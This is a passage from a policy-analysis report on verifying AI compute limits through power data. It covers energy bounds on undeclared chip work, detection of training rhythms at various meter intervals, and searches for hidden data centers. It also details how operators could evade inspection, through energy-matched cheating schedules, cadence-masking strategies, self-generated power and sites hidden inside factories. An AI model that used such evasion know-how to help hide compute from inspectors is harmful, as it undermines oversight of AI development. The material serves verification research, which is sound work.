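For their main result, Kimpson and colleagues assume the inspector has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. That narrows r_dec to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and where it falls in that range depends almost entirely on the data.

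To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran the same burst of declared work in successive ten-second windows, adding more 8-bit operations on zeros each time. Each extra operation used about 0.53 picojoules, and they took the lower confidence limit of 0.51 to avoid underestimating how much work an operator could hide. To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip's power in five idle states, from cold to just after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for meter error, the readings ran from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts.

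Each declared operation can therefore free up 2.19 − 1.10 = 1.09 picojoules. A hidden operation takes 0.51 picojoules, so s = 1.09/0.51, or about 2.14. The chip's published 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations per second. Running hidden operations at that rate would take 159 watts, so the 41.2 watts of uncertain overhead give b = 41.2/159, or about 0.26. The 8-bit format is nominally twice as fast as the 16-bit one, so γ is 2. The lines cross at h = 1.74/4.14, or 42% declared utilization, where β is 1.16.

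If an A100's operator declares that the chip was 42% busy, a perfect power meter can't rule out hidden work of up to 116% of what the chip could have done in the declared 16-bit format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses a faster number format. If the hidden work must also use 16-bit numbers, the bound falls to 66%.

The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that real operators may not be able to reach. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and it assumes the hidden work runs at the published peak speed. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues achieved, γ was only 1.25 and the bound was 0.91.

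The experiments also included schedules that did deceive the test. An honest run did its declared work on data that took more energy to process, then sat idle. A cheating run did the same amount of declared work on data that took less energy, then filled the remaining time with hidden 8-bit operations until its total energy matched the honest run's. This hid 0.19 of the chip's capacity at 10% declared utilization and 0.41 at 21.6%, compared with the 0.72 that the formula allows at 21.6%. Above about 24%, the work no longer fitted into the time window at the speeds the experiments could reach. The most an operator could hide on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of its capacity.

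Much of this hidden work would be useless, since multiplying zeros by zeros doesn't train a model. But the demonstration shows that an energy total can almost exactly match the total expected from an honest declaration even when the chip did much more computation than its operator declared.

### What extra information would achieve

Kimpson and colleagues then give the inspector more information, or make stronger assumptions about the operator, and recalculate the bound. Each row of the table also includes the conditions from the rows above it.

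| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The meter is trustworthy, the declared work really ran, and it used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, and knows the clock speed and memory use of the original run | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two measured pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
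| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

Re-running the work removes most of the uncertainty about r_dec. The bound of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the inspector's chip and the operator's, an assumption based on how much A100s differ from one another. With chips from different manufacturers, the difference could be closer to 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the bound to about 0.54.

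The clock speed is a bigger obstacle. It determines the voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that voltage alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work lowers the bound only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing the clock speed from outside is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might work one day. An antenna wouldn't help with a past run, and a utility's records don't show clock speeds. The inspector therefore can't use the later rows of the table unless the operator's own logs are trustworthy.

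An inspector can assume that hidden computation was useful work without having access to the site. Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of a trained language model on real text and found that each hidden operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. Using that value in the formula, without re-running anything, gives a bound of about 0.40. This is probably the most realistic of these figures for an inspector who arrives late, although it is based on two configurations of one model layer on one type of chip. Kimpson and colleagues don't present 2.53 picojoules as a minimum for useful computation in general.

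They also argue that a hidden frontier run would very likely use 16-bit numbers, because training on 8-bit integers isn't a viable way to produce a strong model. That is fair for the A100, but the H100 and its successors also handle 8-bit floating-point numbers, which suit training much better than 8-bit integers do. Patel and Nishball report benchmark training runs that use them. An inspector therefore couldn't safely assume that a run on those chips used the slower 16-bit format.

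### From one chip to a utility meter

All of these figures come from individual A100s, with energy read from a counter built into the chip. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the power feed would also register conversion losses and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty in the overhead. They don't extend the bound to a whole facility, because the operator could divide declared and hidden work among thousands of chips in many ways.

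By a rough calculation, uncertainty about the building's overhead could raise the lowest bound in the table from 0.059 to around 0.2. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100 with its share of the server and network draws about 930 watts at full load, or some 700 watts on average in training. If the inspector doesn't know whether the overhead factor is 1.2 or 1.4, about 140 watts per chip are unexplained, more than four times the 31.3 watts of uncertainty behind the original bound. The inspector could recover much of the lost precision by measuring the cooling plant, if the operator hasn't replaced it since.

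Even the lowest bound, 0.059, can leave a lot of computation unaccounted for at a large site. The 32,000 H100s in the worked example could in theory complete about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the bound held for them, which nobody has shown, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would still be unaccounted for, or about fifteen times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

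This reasoning also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' jobs, inspectors verify the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. An energy total would help check such a register because it limits how much work could be missing from it. But if the register lists jobs that never ran, the energy attributed to them could have powered undeclared work, and β no longer limits how much the operator could hide.

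### Why the claim matters

How useful an energy total is depends on what the operator says the site was doing. Suppose first that the operator of the 32,000 H100s says they were switched off for 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would have used about 90 GWh. If the meter registered 5 GWh, the run would have needed chips 18 times as efficient as the H100s, or 10 times as efficient as the GB200s. Tricks with data or number formats are unlikely to close a gap that large, so if the record is genuine and the site had no other power supply, the run didn't happen there. A reading of 90 GWh would just as firmly refute the claim that the chips were off.

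A claim that the chips were on but idle is harder to test. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured servers with four H100s each at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. An idle server drew about 420 watts, out of a rated maximum of 3,520. At that rate, the example site would draw 3.4 MW before cooling and use 7.3 GWh in 90 days. That is far too little energy for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but enough for one of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

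At the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a claim that a data center was switched off needs careful checking. A run of that size uses only 0.9 GWh on H100s, an average of 0.42 MW over 90 days, and perhaps 0.35 GWh on GB200s with 8-bit numbers. Lights, pumps and security systems at a large site might use that much. The inspector would have to know the building's standby load quite well, or check interval data for the few hours of high power that a fast run would need.

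The claim that a site ran only inference is much harder to test with an energy total. Vercellino and colleagues found that a server answering a steady stream of requests leveled off at about 2.8 to 2.9 kW. When they used their measurements to simulate whole data centers, one that ran training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) peaked at 73% of the rated power of its computing equipment, and one that ran inference peaked at 80%. Their training jobs were small and not tuned for speed, so a frontier training run might well draw more power than inference does, but the two ranges would still overlap.

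The average over a month is even less informative, because it also depends on how many servers were busy. In the simulations, a training site with 80% of its servers in use averaged 59% of rated power. An inference site averaged 53% of rated power with 60% of its servers in use, and 66% with 80% in use. At some level of use between 60% and 80%, the inference site would have the same energy total as the training site.

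An operator who trained a model but declared the work as inference would have no excess energy to explain, because the false declaration would account for all of it. If most of the work really was inference, a forbidden training run could use a very small share of the total energy. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would use about 1% of the 90 GWh in the example, which is close to the meter's error and well within the uncertainty about cooling.

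The inspector could still ask who made the requests. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model. At that rate, 90 GWh would cover 150 billion messages, or about 1.7 billion a day for 90 days. A company with few customers would have trouble explaining that many. But AI agents use far more energy per task than chatbots, and the operator could say its own staff were running them.

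## What a training run looks like at each recording interval

The chips in a training run draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results, so the whole site's load rises and falls with each iteration, about once a second. This swing is the most direct sign in a power record that a site is training a model rather than doing other heavy computing, but only a fast-sampling instrument can record it.

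Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, describe this cycle with a mathematical model. Each modeled run goes through between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). The high-power phase fills 55 to 80% of a cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Cycle length varies by about 10% from one cycle to the next. Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements of chips and servers because operators of the newest data centers hadn't released their own measurements.

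The run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 H100s lasts 90 days and draws an average of 42 MW. With a building overhead factor of 1.2, the computing equipment uses about 35 MW of that. In Ko and Zhu's proportions, the computing load would swing between roughly 39 and 27 MW. Cooling plant can't respond within a second, so the total at the utility's connection would also swing by 12 MW, between about 46 and 34 MW, some 86,000 times a day.

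### Start, plateau, interruptions and end

Over longer periods, a training run's load steps up when the job starts, stays near a plateau day and night, and steps down when the job ends. Inference load usually follows customers' waking hours. But a plateau is only weak evidence of training, since an operator can fill the quiet hours with work that no customer is waiting for, such as processing documents in bulk. A steady training run can also show a daily cycle, because cooling uses more power on hot afternoons.

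Interruptions may be more distinctive. When a chip or network link fails, the other chips can't continue without it, so the whole job usually stops and the operator restarts it from the last saved copy of the model. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or nearly nine a day. The job still did useful work more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption can't have lost more than about 17 minutes. On a power record, each would appear as a sudden fall, a short trough and a return to the previous level. An inference service would seldom produce this pattern, because it runs on many separate groups of chips that rarely all fail at once. Grid faults can produce a similar trough, as they did in Virginia, but they also affect neighboring sites, whose records an inspector can check.

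### The same run at five intervals

A 42 MW load uses about 30,000 MWh in a 30-day month, but a monthly total shows only roughly when a run took place. A bill for 10,000 MWh could reflect 42 MW for ten days or 14 MW for thirty. Bills for large customers often also list the month's highest demand, and a peak of 42 MW would rule out a steady 14 MW load.

Hourly data show when the run started and ended to within an hour, the height of the plateau, and whether it held through nights and weekends. Interruptions are harder to recognize. If an interruption cuts the load from 42 to 10 MW for 15 minutes, the hourly reading falls to 34 MW, the same as for a steady 34 MW load. In 15-minute data, the same interruption appears as one reading of 10 MW, or as two partly reduced readings if it falls across a boundary between intervals. Either way, the recorded energy is about 8 MWh less than it would have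 been without the interruption. An inspector with 15-minute data could therefore count most interruptions of that length.

The cadence is a different matter, because a 15-minute reading averages about 900 cycles. When a meter averages a steady oscillation of frequency f over a window of length τ, the fraction of its size that remains is:

|sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|

This fraction comes from averaging a cosine wave over the window. Peaks and troughs cancel, so only the incomplete cycle at the end contributes. The numerator is never more than 1, so the share of the swing that remains is at most 1/(πfτ). With f at 1 Hz and τ at 900 seconds, that limit is 0.00035, so a 12 MW swing would leave at most about 4 kW in the readings. The revenue meter's error at 42 MW could be 300 kW. The plateau remains in the readings because it changes so slowly that fτ is close to zero, where the fraction is close to 1.

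Sampling rate sets a second limit, because readings can show an oscillation at its true frequency only if there are more than two per cycle. Any faster oscillation that gets through the averaging appears at a false, lower frequency, an error called aliasing. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. A PMU reporting 30 times a second showed a 25 MW swing at about 7.5 Hz, but a fault recorder at the same place showed that the swing was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU could correctly show only frequencies below 15 Hz, so the oscillation appeared at roughly 30 − 23 = 7 Hz, and the instrument's filters removed about half of its size.

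Control-room telemetry comes much closer to matching the cadence, but its readings are usually still too infrequent to capture it. Readings taken every four seconds can only capture frequencies up to 0.125 Hz. If the substation device averages over the full four seconds, about 8% of the swing, or 1 MW, can remain in the readings. A cadence of 0.9 Hz would then appear as a slow 0.1 Hz wave. This wave would be hard to recognize because irregular cycle lengths spread the cadence over about 0.06 Hz, half of the range that such readings can cover.

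Telemetry preserves more if the device sends near-instantaneous values. Successive readings then land at random points in the cycle and jump between 34 and 46 MW, which shows the size of the swing but not its rate. The size alone is informative, because thousands of independent inference requests largely average out and shouldn't move a large site's load by a quarter from one reading to the next. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at Dominion, the Virginia utility. A line feeding a data center set off overload alarms intermittently because the control room's slow readings caught only some peaks of a faster swing.

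Telemetry collected by the control-room system, known as SCADA, could also help detect a training run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes an index of how closely the loads at several substations move together. The index should be about 1/N for N substations with unrelated loads, and it approaches 1 as the loads rise and fall in unison. The method needs no labeled examples of training. So far its developers have tried it on a grid simulator, and other causes, such as a heat wave, could also make the loads at several sites move together.

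At 30 readings a second, averaging removes almost nothing from a 1 Hz swing. Chatterjee and colleagues applied one utility's oscillation test to a simulated 1 Hz swing, first using raw waveforms and then PMU values, and measured practically the same swing size with both. The international standard for PMUs guarantees their accuracy for oscillations up to 2 Hz in the fast-response class and up to 5 Hz in the other class. Every cadence in Ko and Zhu's range is within both limits.

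| Recording interval | Readings in 90 days | Cycles per reading | Share of the 1 Hz swing that can survive averaging | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 3 or 4 | 2.6 million | Practically none | Total energy |
| Hour | 2,160 | 3,600 | 0.01% | Start, end, plateau, long interruptions |
| 15 minutes | 8,640 | 900 | 0.04% | Most interruptions as well |
| 4 seconds | 1.9 million | 4 | 8%, or all of it in instantaneous values | Exact times of steps, perhaps the size of the swing |
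| 1/30 second | 233 million | 1/30 | Over 99% | The cadence itself |

### Following a cadence that drifts

Even when the recording interval is short, an inspector has to distinguish the training cadence from everything else that makes the load fluctuate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector for this and tested it on simulated data centers (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In the simulations, one dominant job takes 90% of the AI load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the dominant job as training, which is simulated using Ko and Zhu's model, or inference.

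Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote one. It combines a constant load, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz that slowly vary in strength, and short bursts when new requests arrive. They deliberately made it noisy, with stronger fluctuations than training has at the frequencies that matter, but no steady rhythm.

They also let the training cadence drift. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours, so the cadence doesn't stay at one frequency. A test that looks for a single sharp peak then loses it. The new detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a wandering frequency:

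1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and starts eight seconds after the one before.
2. For each frame, calculate how strongly the load fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each strength by the median for its frame and take the logarithm. The result, L, is high where one frequency stands out.
4. Choose one frequency in every frame so that the path they form has the highest total L, after subtracting a penalty of 1 for each step to a neighboring frequency.
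5. Divide that total by the number of frames to get a score, V, and compare it with a threshold.

In symbols, with N frames and k_j as the frequency step chosen in frame j:

V = (1/N) × max[ΣL(k_j, j) − Σ|k_j − k_(j−1)|]

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all by keeping only the best path to each frequency as it moves from frame to frame. In a training trace, the path can stay on the cadence and get a high L in almost every frame. In an inference trace, the strongest frequency changes at random, so a path either misses it or incurs penalties for following it. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of the traces without a dominant training run exceeded. One inference trace they show as an example scored 0.73.

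At this 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. Its lowest detection rate was 96%, at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A conventional search for a fixed peak found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz. A benchmark test found every run, but it was given the average spectrum of both kinds of load in advance, which no inspector would have.

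These results require at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was about as damaging, even when the meter reported 20 times a second, because the formula gives a surviving fraction of exactly zero at 1 Hz and τ = 1 second. At τ = 0.5 seconds, the fraction is 64%. Two readings a second is enough only because the simulated meter has no anti-aliasing filter, so the detector can find a cadence that has folded back into its range. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

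Interval data are too coarse to meet this requirement by a factor of hundreds or more, and telemetry every few seconds is also too coarse. A PMU meets it comfortably. In the standard's reference designs, a PMU calculates each value from between two and about 19 cycles of the grid's 60 Hz wave, or at most a third of a second.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight strategies an operator might use to hide the cadence, and most achieved very little. The strongest hid 73% of five-minute windows. But a real run spans thousands of windows, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive ones, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate for the whole period. Of the runs that used the strongest strategy, 13% escaped detection when observed for a day. A longer record might not help much in detecting those runs, because the evidence didn't build up over time for nearly all of them.

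The strategy also needed 93% more compute to reach the same training result. In the example, that would raise the site's consumption from 90 to about 174 GWh, which a revenue meter would record. Kimpson and colleagues measured this increase on a model with only 30 million weights, so it could be quite different for a frontier run.

### Other loads with a steady rhythm

The detector finds a repeating schedule, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested it alongside more elaborate classifiers, which separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then gave the classifiers five loads that weren't training, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI, the cycling of a power controller, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Every classifier labeled each of the five as training in at least 97% of traces. A faster meter wouldn't help, because two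 loads with the same power pattern look the same at any reading rate.

Some of these loads are likely at an honest site. Offline inference on large batches can repeat the same sequence of computing and data transfer, and so can a group of servers that handles only the first stage of each request. A chip's own power management can also produce a rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues measured at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single A100. This rhythm should matter less at a large site, because controllers on separate chips aren't synchronized. Their combined fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the fluctuation from training grows in proportion to the number. With 32,000 chips, the controllers' rhythm would shrink by a factor of about 180 relative to training.

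Electrical equipment usually oscillates much faster than a training run's power draw. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) analyzed several months of Dominion's PMU data on a 14.7 to 14.8 Hz oscillation from a data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the owner later confirmed its backup power units were responsible. An inspector is unlikely to mistake an oscillation that fast for training.

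Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the frequencies their own instruments produce, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors do the same for each facility. They also suggest setting the detector's threshold from periods when the site was known not to be training. Both steps are difficult for a run that is already over, because the operator may have replaced the hardware and an inspector can't take the operator's word for which past months were free of training. The first months of inspected operation could serve as a reference if the equipment and the inference service haven't changed much.

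Training that an agreement allows can also produce a cadence. The detector can't measure how large a run was, so an inspector would have to consider the cadence together with the energy total, and the result would be uncertain.

### Measurements from real equipment

The detector's results depend on how realistic the simulated traces are. Ko and Zhu compared only the general appearance of their traces with public ones, though researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them the patterns matched their experience. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on the electrical behavior of data centers and similar loads, and found that nearly all simulation studies of power swings caused by workloads use artificial load profiles or ones derived from computer activity logs. The inference model has even less support, since Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of its fluctuations themselves.

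The public dataset from Vercellino and colleagues partly solves this problem. It contains ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the detector, from H100 servers that trained an image generator, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B and answered requests. But the largest training jobs used only 16 servers, or 64 chips, and the readings come from sensors inside the servers, with an error of about 5% for the AI chips. They don't show how power supplies, cooling and thousands of other chips would change the pattern before it reached a utility's instrument. Vercellino and colleagues also mention a trace published by large computing companies, but it covers only a few minutes and omits the actual power levels.

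The size of the power swings depends heavily on the number of chips. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the cadence changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or 0.4%. A single chip hardly pauses because it has no others to wait for. The 30% drop in Ko and Zhu's model requires many synchronized chips, and nobody has published a long, calibrated facility-level trace of a known frontier run that would confirm it.

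Dominion's data come closest to what an inspector would have. In July 2025, soon after a line went out of service, Dominion's engineers noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW at 0.4 Hz on another line and first suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra and colleagues traced the swings to a single data center rated at 100 MW and found that its load had the same rhythm before and after the outage. The outage had only pushed more of the site's power through the second line.

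They then went back through about a year of PMU data, to when the site first drew power. Processing all of it at 30 readings a second would have taken too much computing, so they used coarser versions that preserved everything below 1 Hz. The load had switched between several rhythms, each lasting at least several days. One at 0.7 Hz ran from mid-June to early September 2024 and never returned. The most common was at 0.2 Hz, and the one at 0.4 Hz appeared only after nearly a year.

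The utility used its own stored records to reconstruct when a customer's computers had changed their pattern of work, which is very nearly the inspector's task. But Mishra and colleagues don't say what the computers were doing. The rhythms would fit a series of long training jobs, but they might equally come from something else. The 0.2 Hz rhythm is also below the range that Kimpson and colleagues search. They say an inspector could extend the range downward by using longer frames, which seems worthwhile given Dominion's data.

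Training may produce smaller power swings at newer sites because utilities have begun to limit them. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed limits, including a Texas rule against repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. The example site's 12 MW swing would break that rule, so its operator would have to smooth the load, perhaps with batteries. A swing just under such a limit would still be easy to find in PMU data from the site's own line.

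### Picking up the cadence from a distance

Many data centers have no PMU on their own line, so an inspector might hope to use PMUs elsewhere. When a large load swings, generators speed up and slow down slightly, which changes the grid's frequency.

Ko and Zhu simulated this on a simplified model of the western North American grid. They added seven data centers of 1,000 MW each, together 11.5% of the total load, and treated a fifth of each site's load as fluctuating AI work. The frequency at the generators swung by up to about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough, mostly at a rate near 1 Hz. At that rate, the grid's frequency matched the data centers' demand fairly closely, with a coherence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model of part of the eastern grid with three such sites, the largest swing was about 0.1 Hz.

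Swings on a real grid would probably be much smaller. The western model had natural oscillations at about 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz that were unstable even without the data centers, and the one at 1.06 Hz amplified the cadence. No operator could run a grid in that condition for long. The loss of some 3,800 MW of load in Virginia in July 2026 raised the frequency of the eastern grid only to 60.092 Hz. A lasting swing of 0.2 Hz would therefore be an emergency, and operators would deal with it long before an inspector looked for it. Ko and Zhu studied the danger to the grid and didn't test whether a PMU could identify a training run.

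Dominion's measurements suggest that a modest swing fades within a short distance. Mishra and colleagues looked for the 0.4 Hz rhythm at the nearest power plant, which has four generators and a capacity of 700 MW, and found no meaningful trace. The swing was clear on the line that supplied the data center's area. At the next major substation it divided among two transformers and three other lines, so each carried only a small part of the 10 to 15 MW.

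A 1,000 MW site devoted to one training run could cause a swing many times larger, and a long record might make a faint swing detectable. The inspector would still have to work out which site caused the swing. When Ko and Zhu spread their data centers across the grid, the cadences excited more of its natural oscillations, and the pattern varied more from one simulation to the next. A distant PMU would record a mixture of several sites and the grid's own response. Dominion's engineers could identify the source because they had recorders at four substations in the immediate area. They compared how strongly each line and load took part in the swing and found that one of the data center's two feeds carried all of the site's share. They then used the relationship between power and voltage to confirm that the swing began there.

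## Finding undeclared computing sites from electricity records

All the methods described so far assume that the inspector knows where the data center is. But a state that wanted to break an agreement could train its model at an undeclared site. The inspector would then have to search a whole region's electricity records for customers whose use looks like computing.

### A large load that hardly varies

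Most buildings use far more electricity by day than at night. An office complex that peaks at 10 MW on a weekday afternoon might average 4 MW over the year, which gives it a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of 0.4. A training run draws nearly constant power, so its load factor is close to 1. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to search for in utility records as a high, continuous, flat load with little difference between day and night.

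Interval data are detailed enough for this search, and monthly bills could work too if they list peak demand. The inspector would list every customer above a chosen size, calculate their load factors, and rule out those whose known business explains the result. Older records also help. A warehouse that used 200 kW for years and now draws a steady 10 MW is worth visiting, even if its owner says it is still used for storage.

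Ruling out customers is the hard part, because many businesses run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. The closest match is a cryptocurrency mine, a building full of specialized computers that run nonstop to earn digital currency. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

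A search for one kind of hidden site can easily find another. Fortune (2021) reported that British police raided a suspected cannabis farm in 2021 and found a bitcoin mine. The search can also miss inference sites because their load often has a daily cycle.

### More candidates at smaller sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten assess the search for sites of several sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They allow about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so a site with 10,000 would draw about 10 MW. The figures of 1.3 to 1.56 kW used earlier would give 13 to 16 MW, which would make the site slightly easier to find.

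Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Their estimate is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Even so, an inspectorate could plausibly check a few thousand sites, especially if it only had to cover one country.

At 1 MW, the estimated number of data centers rises to between 1,325 and 30,000, and the load also resembles that of a large hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. A 100 kW site is hard to distinguish from mid-size businesses that run refrigeration or other equipment all night. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States alone has millions of such customers.

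The table gives their ratings of power monitoring for each size of site. The last column, calculated separately, shows how long such a site would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per H100, as in the earlier example.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate load | Works if nobody is hiding the site? | Works against deliberate concealment? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
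|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | Partly | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Partly | No | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Partly | No | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | No | No | 290 days |

An agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, can't rely on searching electricity records, because a site that uses about as much electricity as a supermarket could exceed the limit in under a year. But two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach. A violator who wanted to reach it sooner could run 100,000 H100s for most of a year, but the site would then draw at least 100 MW, which is enough to stand out in the records.

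More efficient chips make the search harder. By the figures used earlier, about 4,000 GB200s can do the work of 10,000 H100s and would draw 7.5 MW instead of 13 MW. A search that ignored every customer below 10 MW would already miss the GB200s.

Satellite images can help narrow the list. A 10 MW computing site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of those below. They acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Images complement electricity records well because they can reveal too much cooling on a building whose bill is plausible, while the records can reveal an unusually high bill for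 a building that looks ordinary from above.

### When someone is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of any size fairly easy to hide from power monitoring, mainly because it can generate its own electricity. The search also needs the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a data center is unlikely to allow. They tentatively conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that all the search methods combined couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They list concealment among the subjects they have not studied enough.

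Chip production figures give a rough upper limit on how much computing could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

A state could also place a data center inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Wasil and colleagues also mention power plants as a possible location. An inspector could compare the factory's electricity use with its output. Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that diverted 10 MW to computers for a year would produce about 6,000 tonnes less than its electricity use implied. The shortfall would be obvious at a small smelter, but a large one makes several hundred thousand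 tonnes a year, and a shortfall of 2% could be mistaken for ordinary inefficiency.

For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, so monitoring production is practical. Advances in distributed training, which splits one training run among several sites, may also let many small data centers do the work of a large one. A violator could then replace one conspicuous 10 MW load with ten 1 MW loads, each similar to those of thousands of other customers.

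### Reading the Urals grid from a photograph

American intelligence faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much nuclear material the Soviet Union was producing. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt (1967) describes how Charles Reeves, his colleague at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), estimated the electricity supply to three nuclear sites in the Urals. The output of such plants is proportional to the power they consume, so production could be estimated from the electricity supply.

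The Soviet government kept information about electricity in the Urals secret. But in July 1958 the magazine *Ogonyok* published a photograph of the regional grid's control room in Sverdlovsk that showed a large diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves, who had once directed power flows from a similar room in Boston, didn't know what the symbols meant or how much of the region the diagram covered.

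He began with one unusually long panel, which he recognized as a hydroelectric station near Perm because a Soviet trade journal had shown the same arrangement of power lines. He learned from published reports where those lines led, which let him identify the panels they connected to. He suspected that certain dots stood for generators. The photograph showed eight dots at one other power station and five at another, which matched the number of generators a British delegation had counted at each in 1957. Large substations that no city needed probably fed the nuclear sites.

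Some important lines were cut off at the top of the photograph. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line running from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura toward Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway on a map and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. He later recalled using 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Balloon cameras had also photographed the paths of power lines through the forest.

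In April 1959, eight months after he first saw the picture, Reeves estimated the supply to the enrichment plant at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. He also estimated 150 MW, give or take 30%, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, and up to 100 MW for an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. A U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites that July. Lowenhaupt reports that analysts found from the photographs that the estimate for the enrichment plant was about 10% too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so analysts couldn't use the flight to check the estimate for the reactor.

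The Urals case shows that an outsider can estimate a site's power supply without utility records, even in a state as uncooperative as the Soviet Union. But the CIA already knew or suspected where all three sites were, although the Soviet Union had built its nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. Reeves therefore wasn't looking for unknown sites. The power estimate also didn't reveal what the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was for. The U-2 photographs showed that the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons there.

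The enrichment plant was also very large. It took roughly 15% of the region's available capacity, which the CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* puts at about 6,500 MW. A margin of 15% on 1,000 MW is 150 MW, enough for about 96,000 H100s at 1.56 kW each. Other CIA analysts estimated the region's total generation and subtracted ordinary consumption to find what the nuclear sites used. With that method, a 2% error in a total of 6,500 MW would be enough to hide thirteen 10 MW data centers.

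An inspector would also want a history of the site's power use, but the photograph showed the network at only one moment. Lowenhaupt writes that he needed another year of work with the CIA's economists to reconstruct how much power the nuclear sites received from 1947 to 1957. That work produced estimates of past supply, not measurements of when the load rose and fell.

### Malaysia's search for stolen electricity

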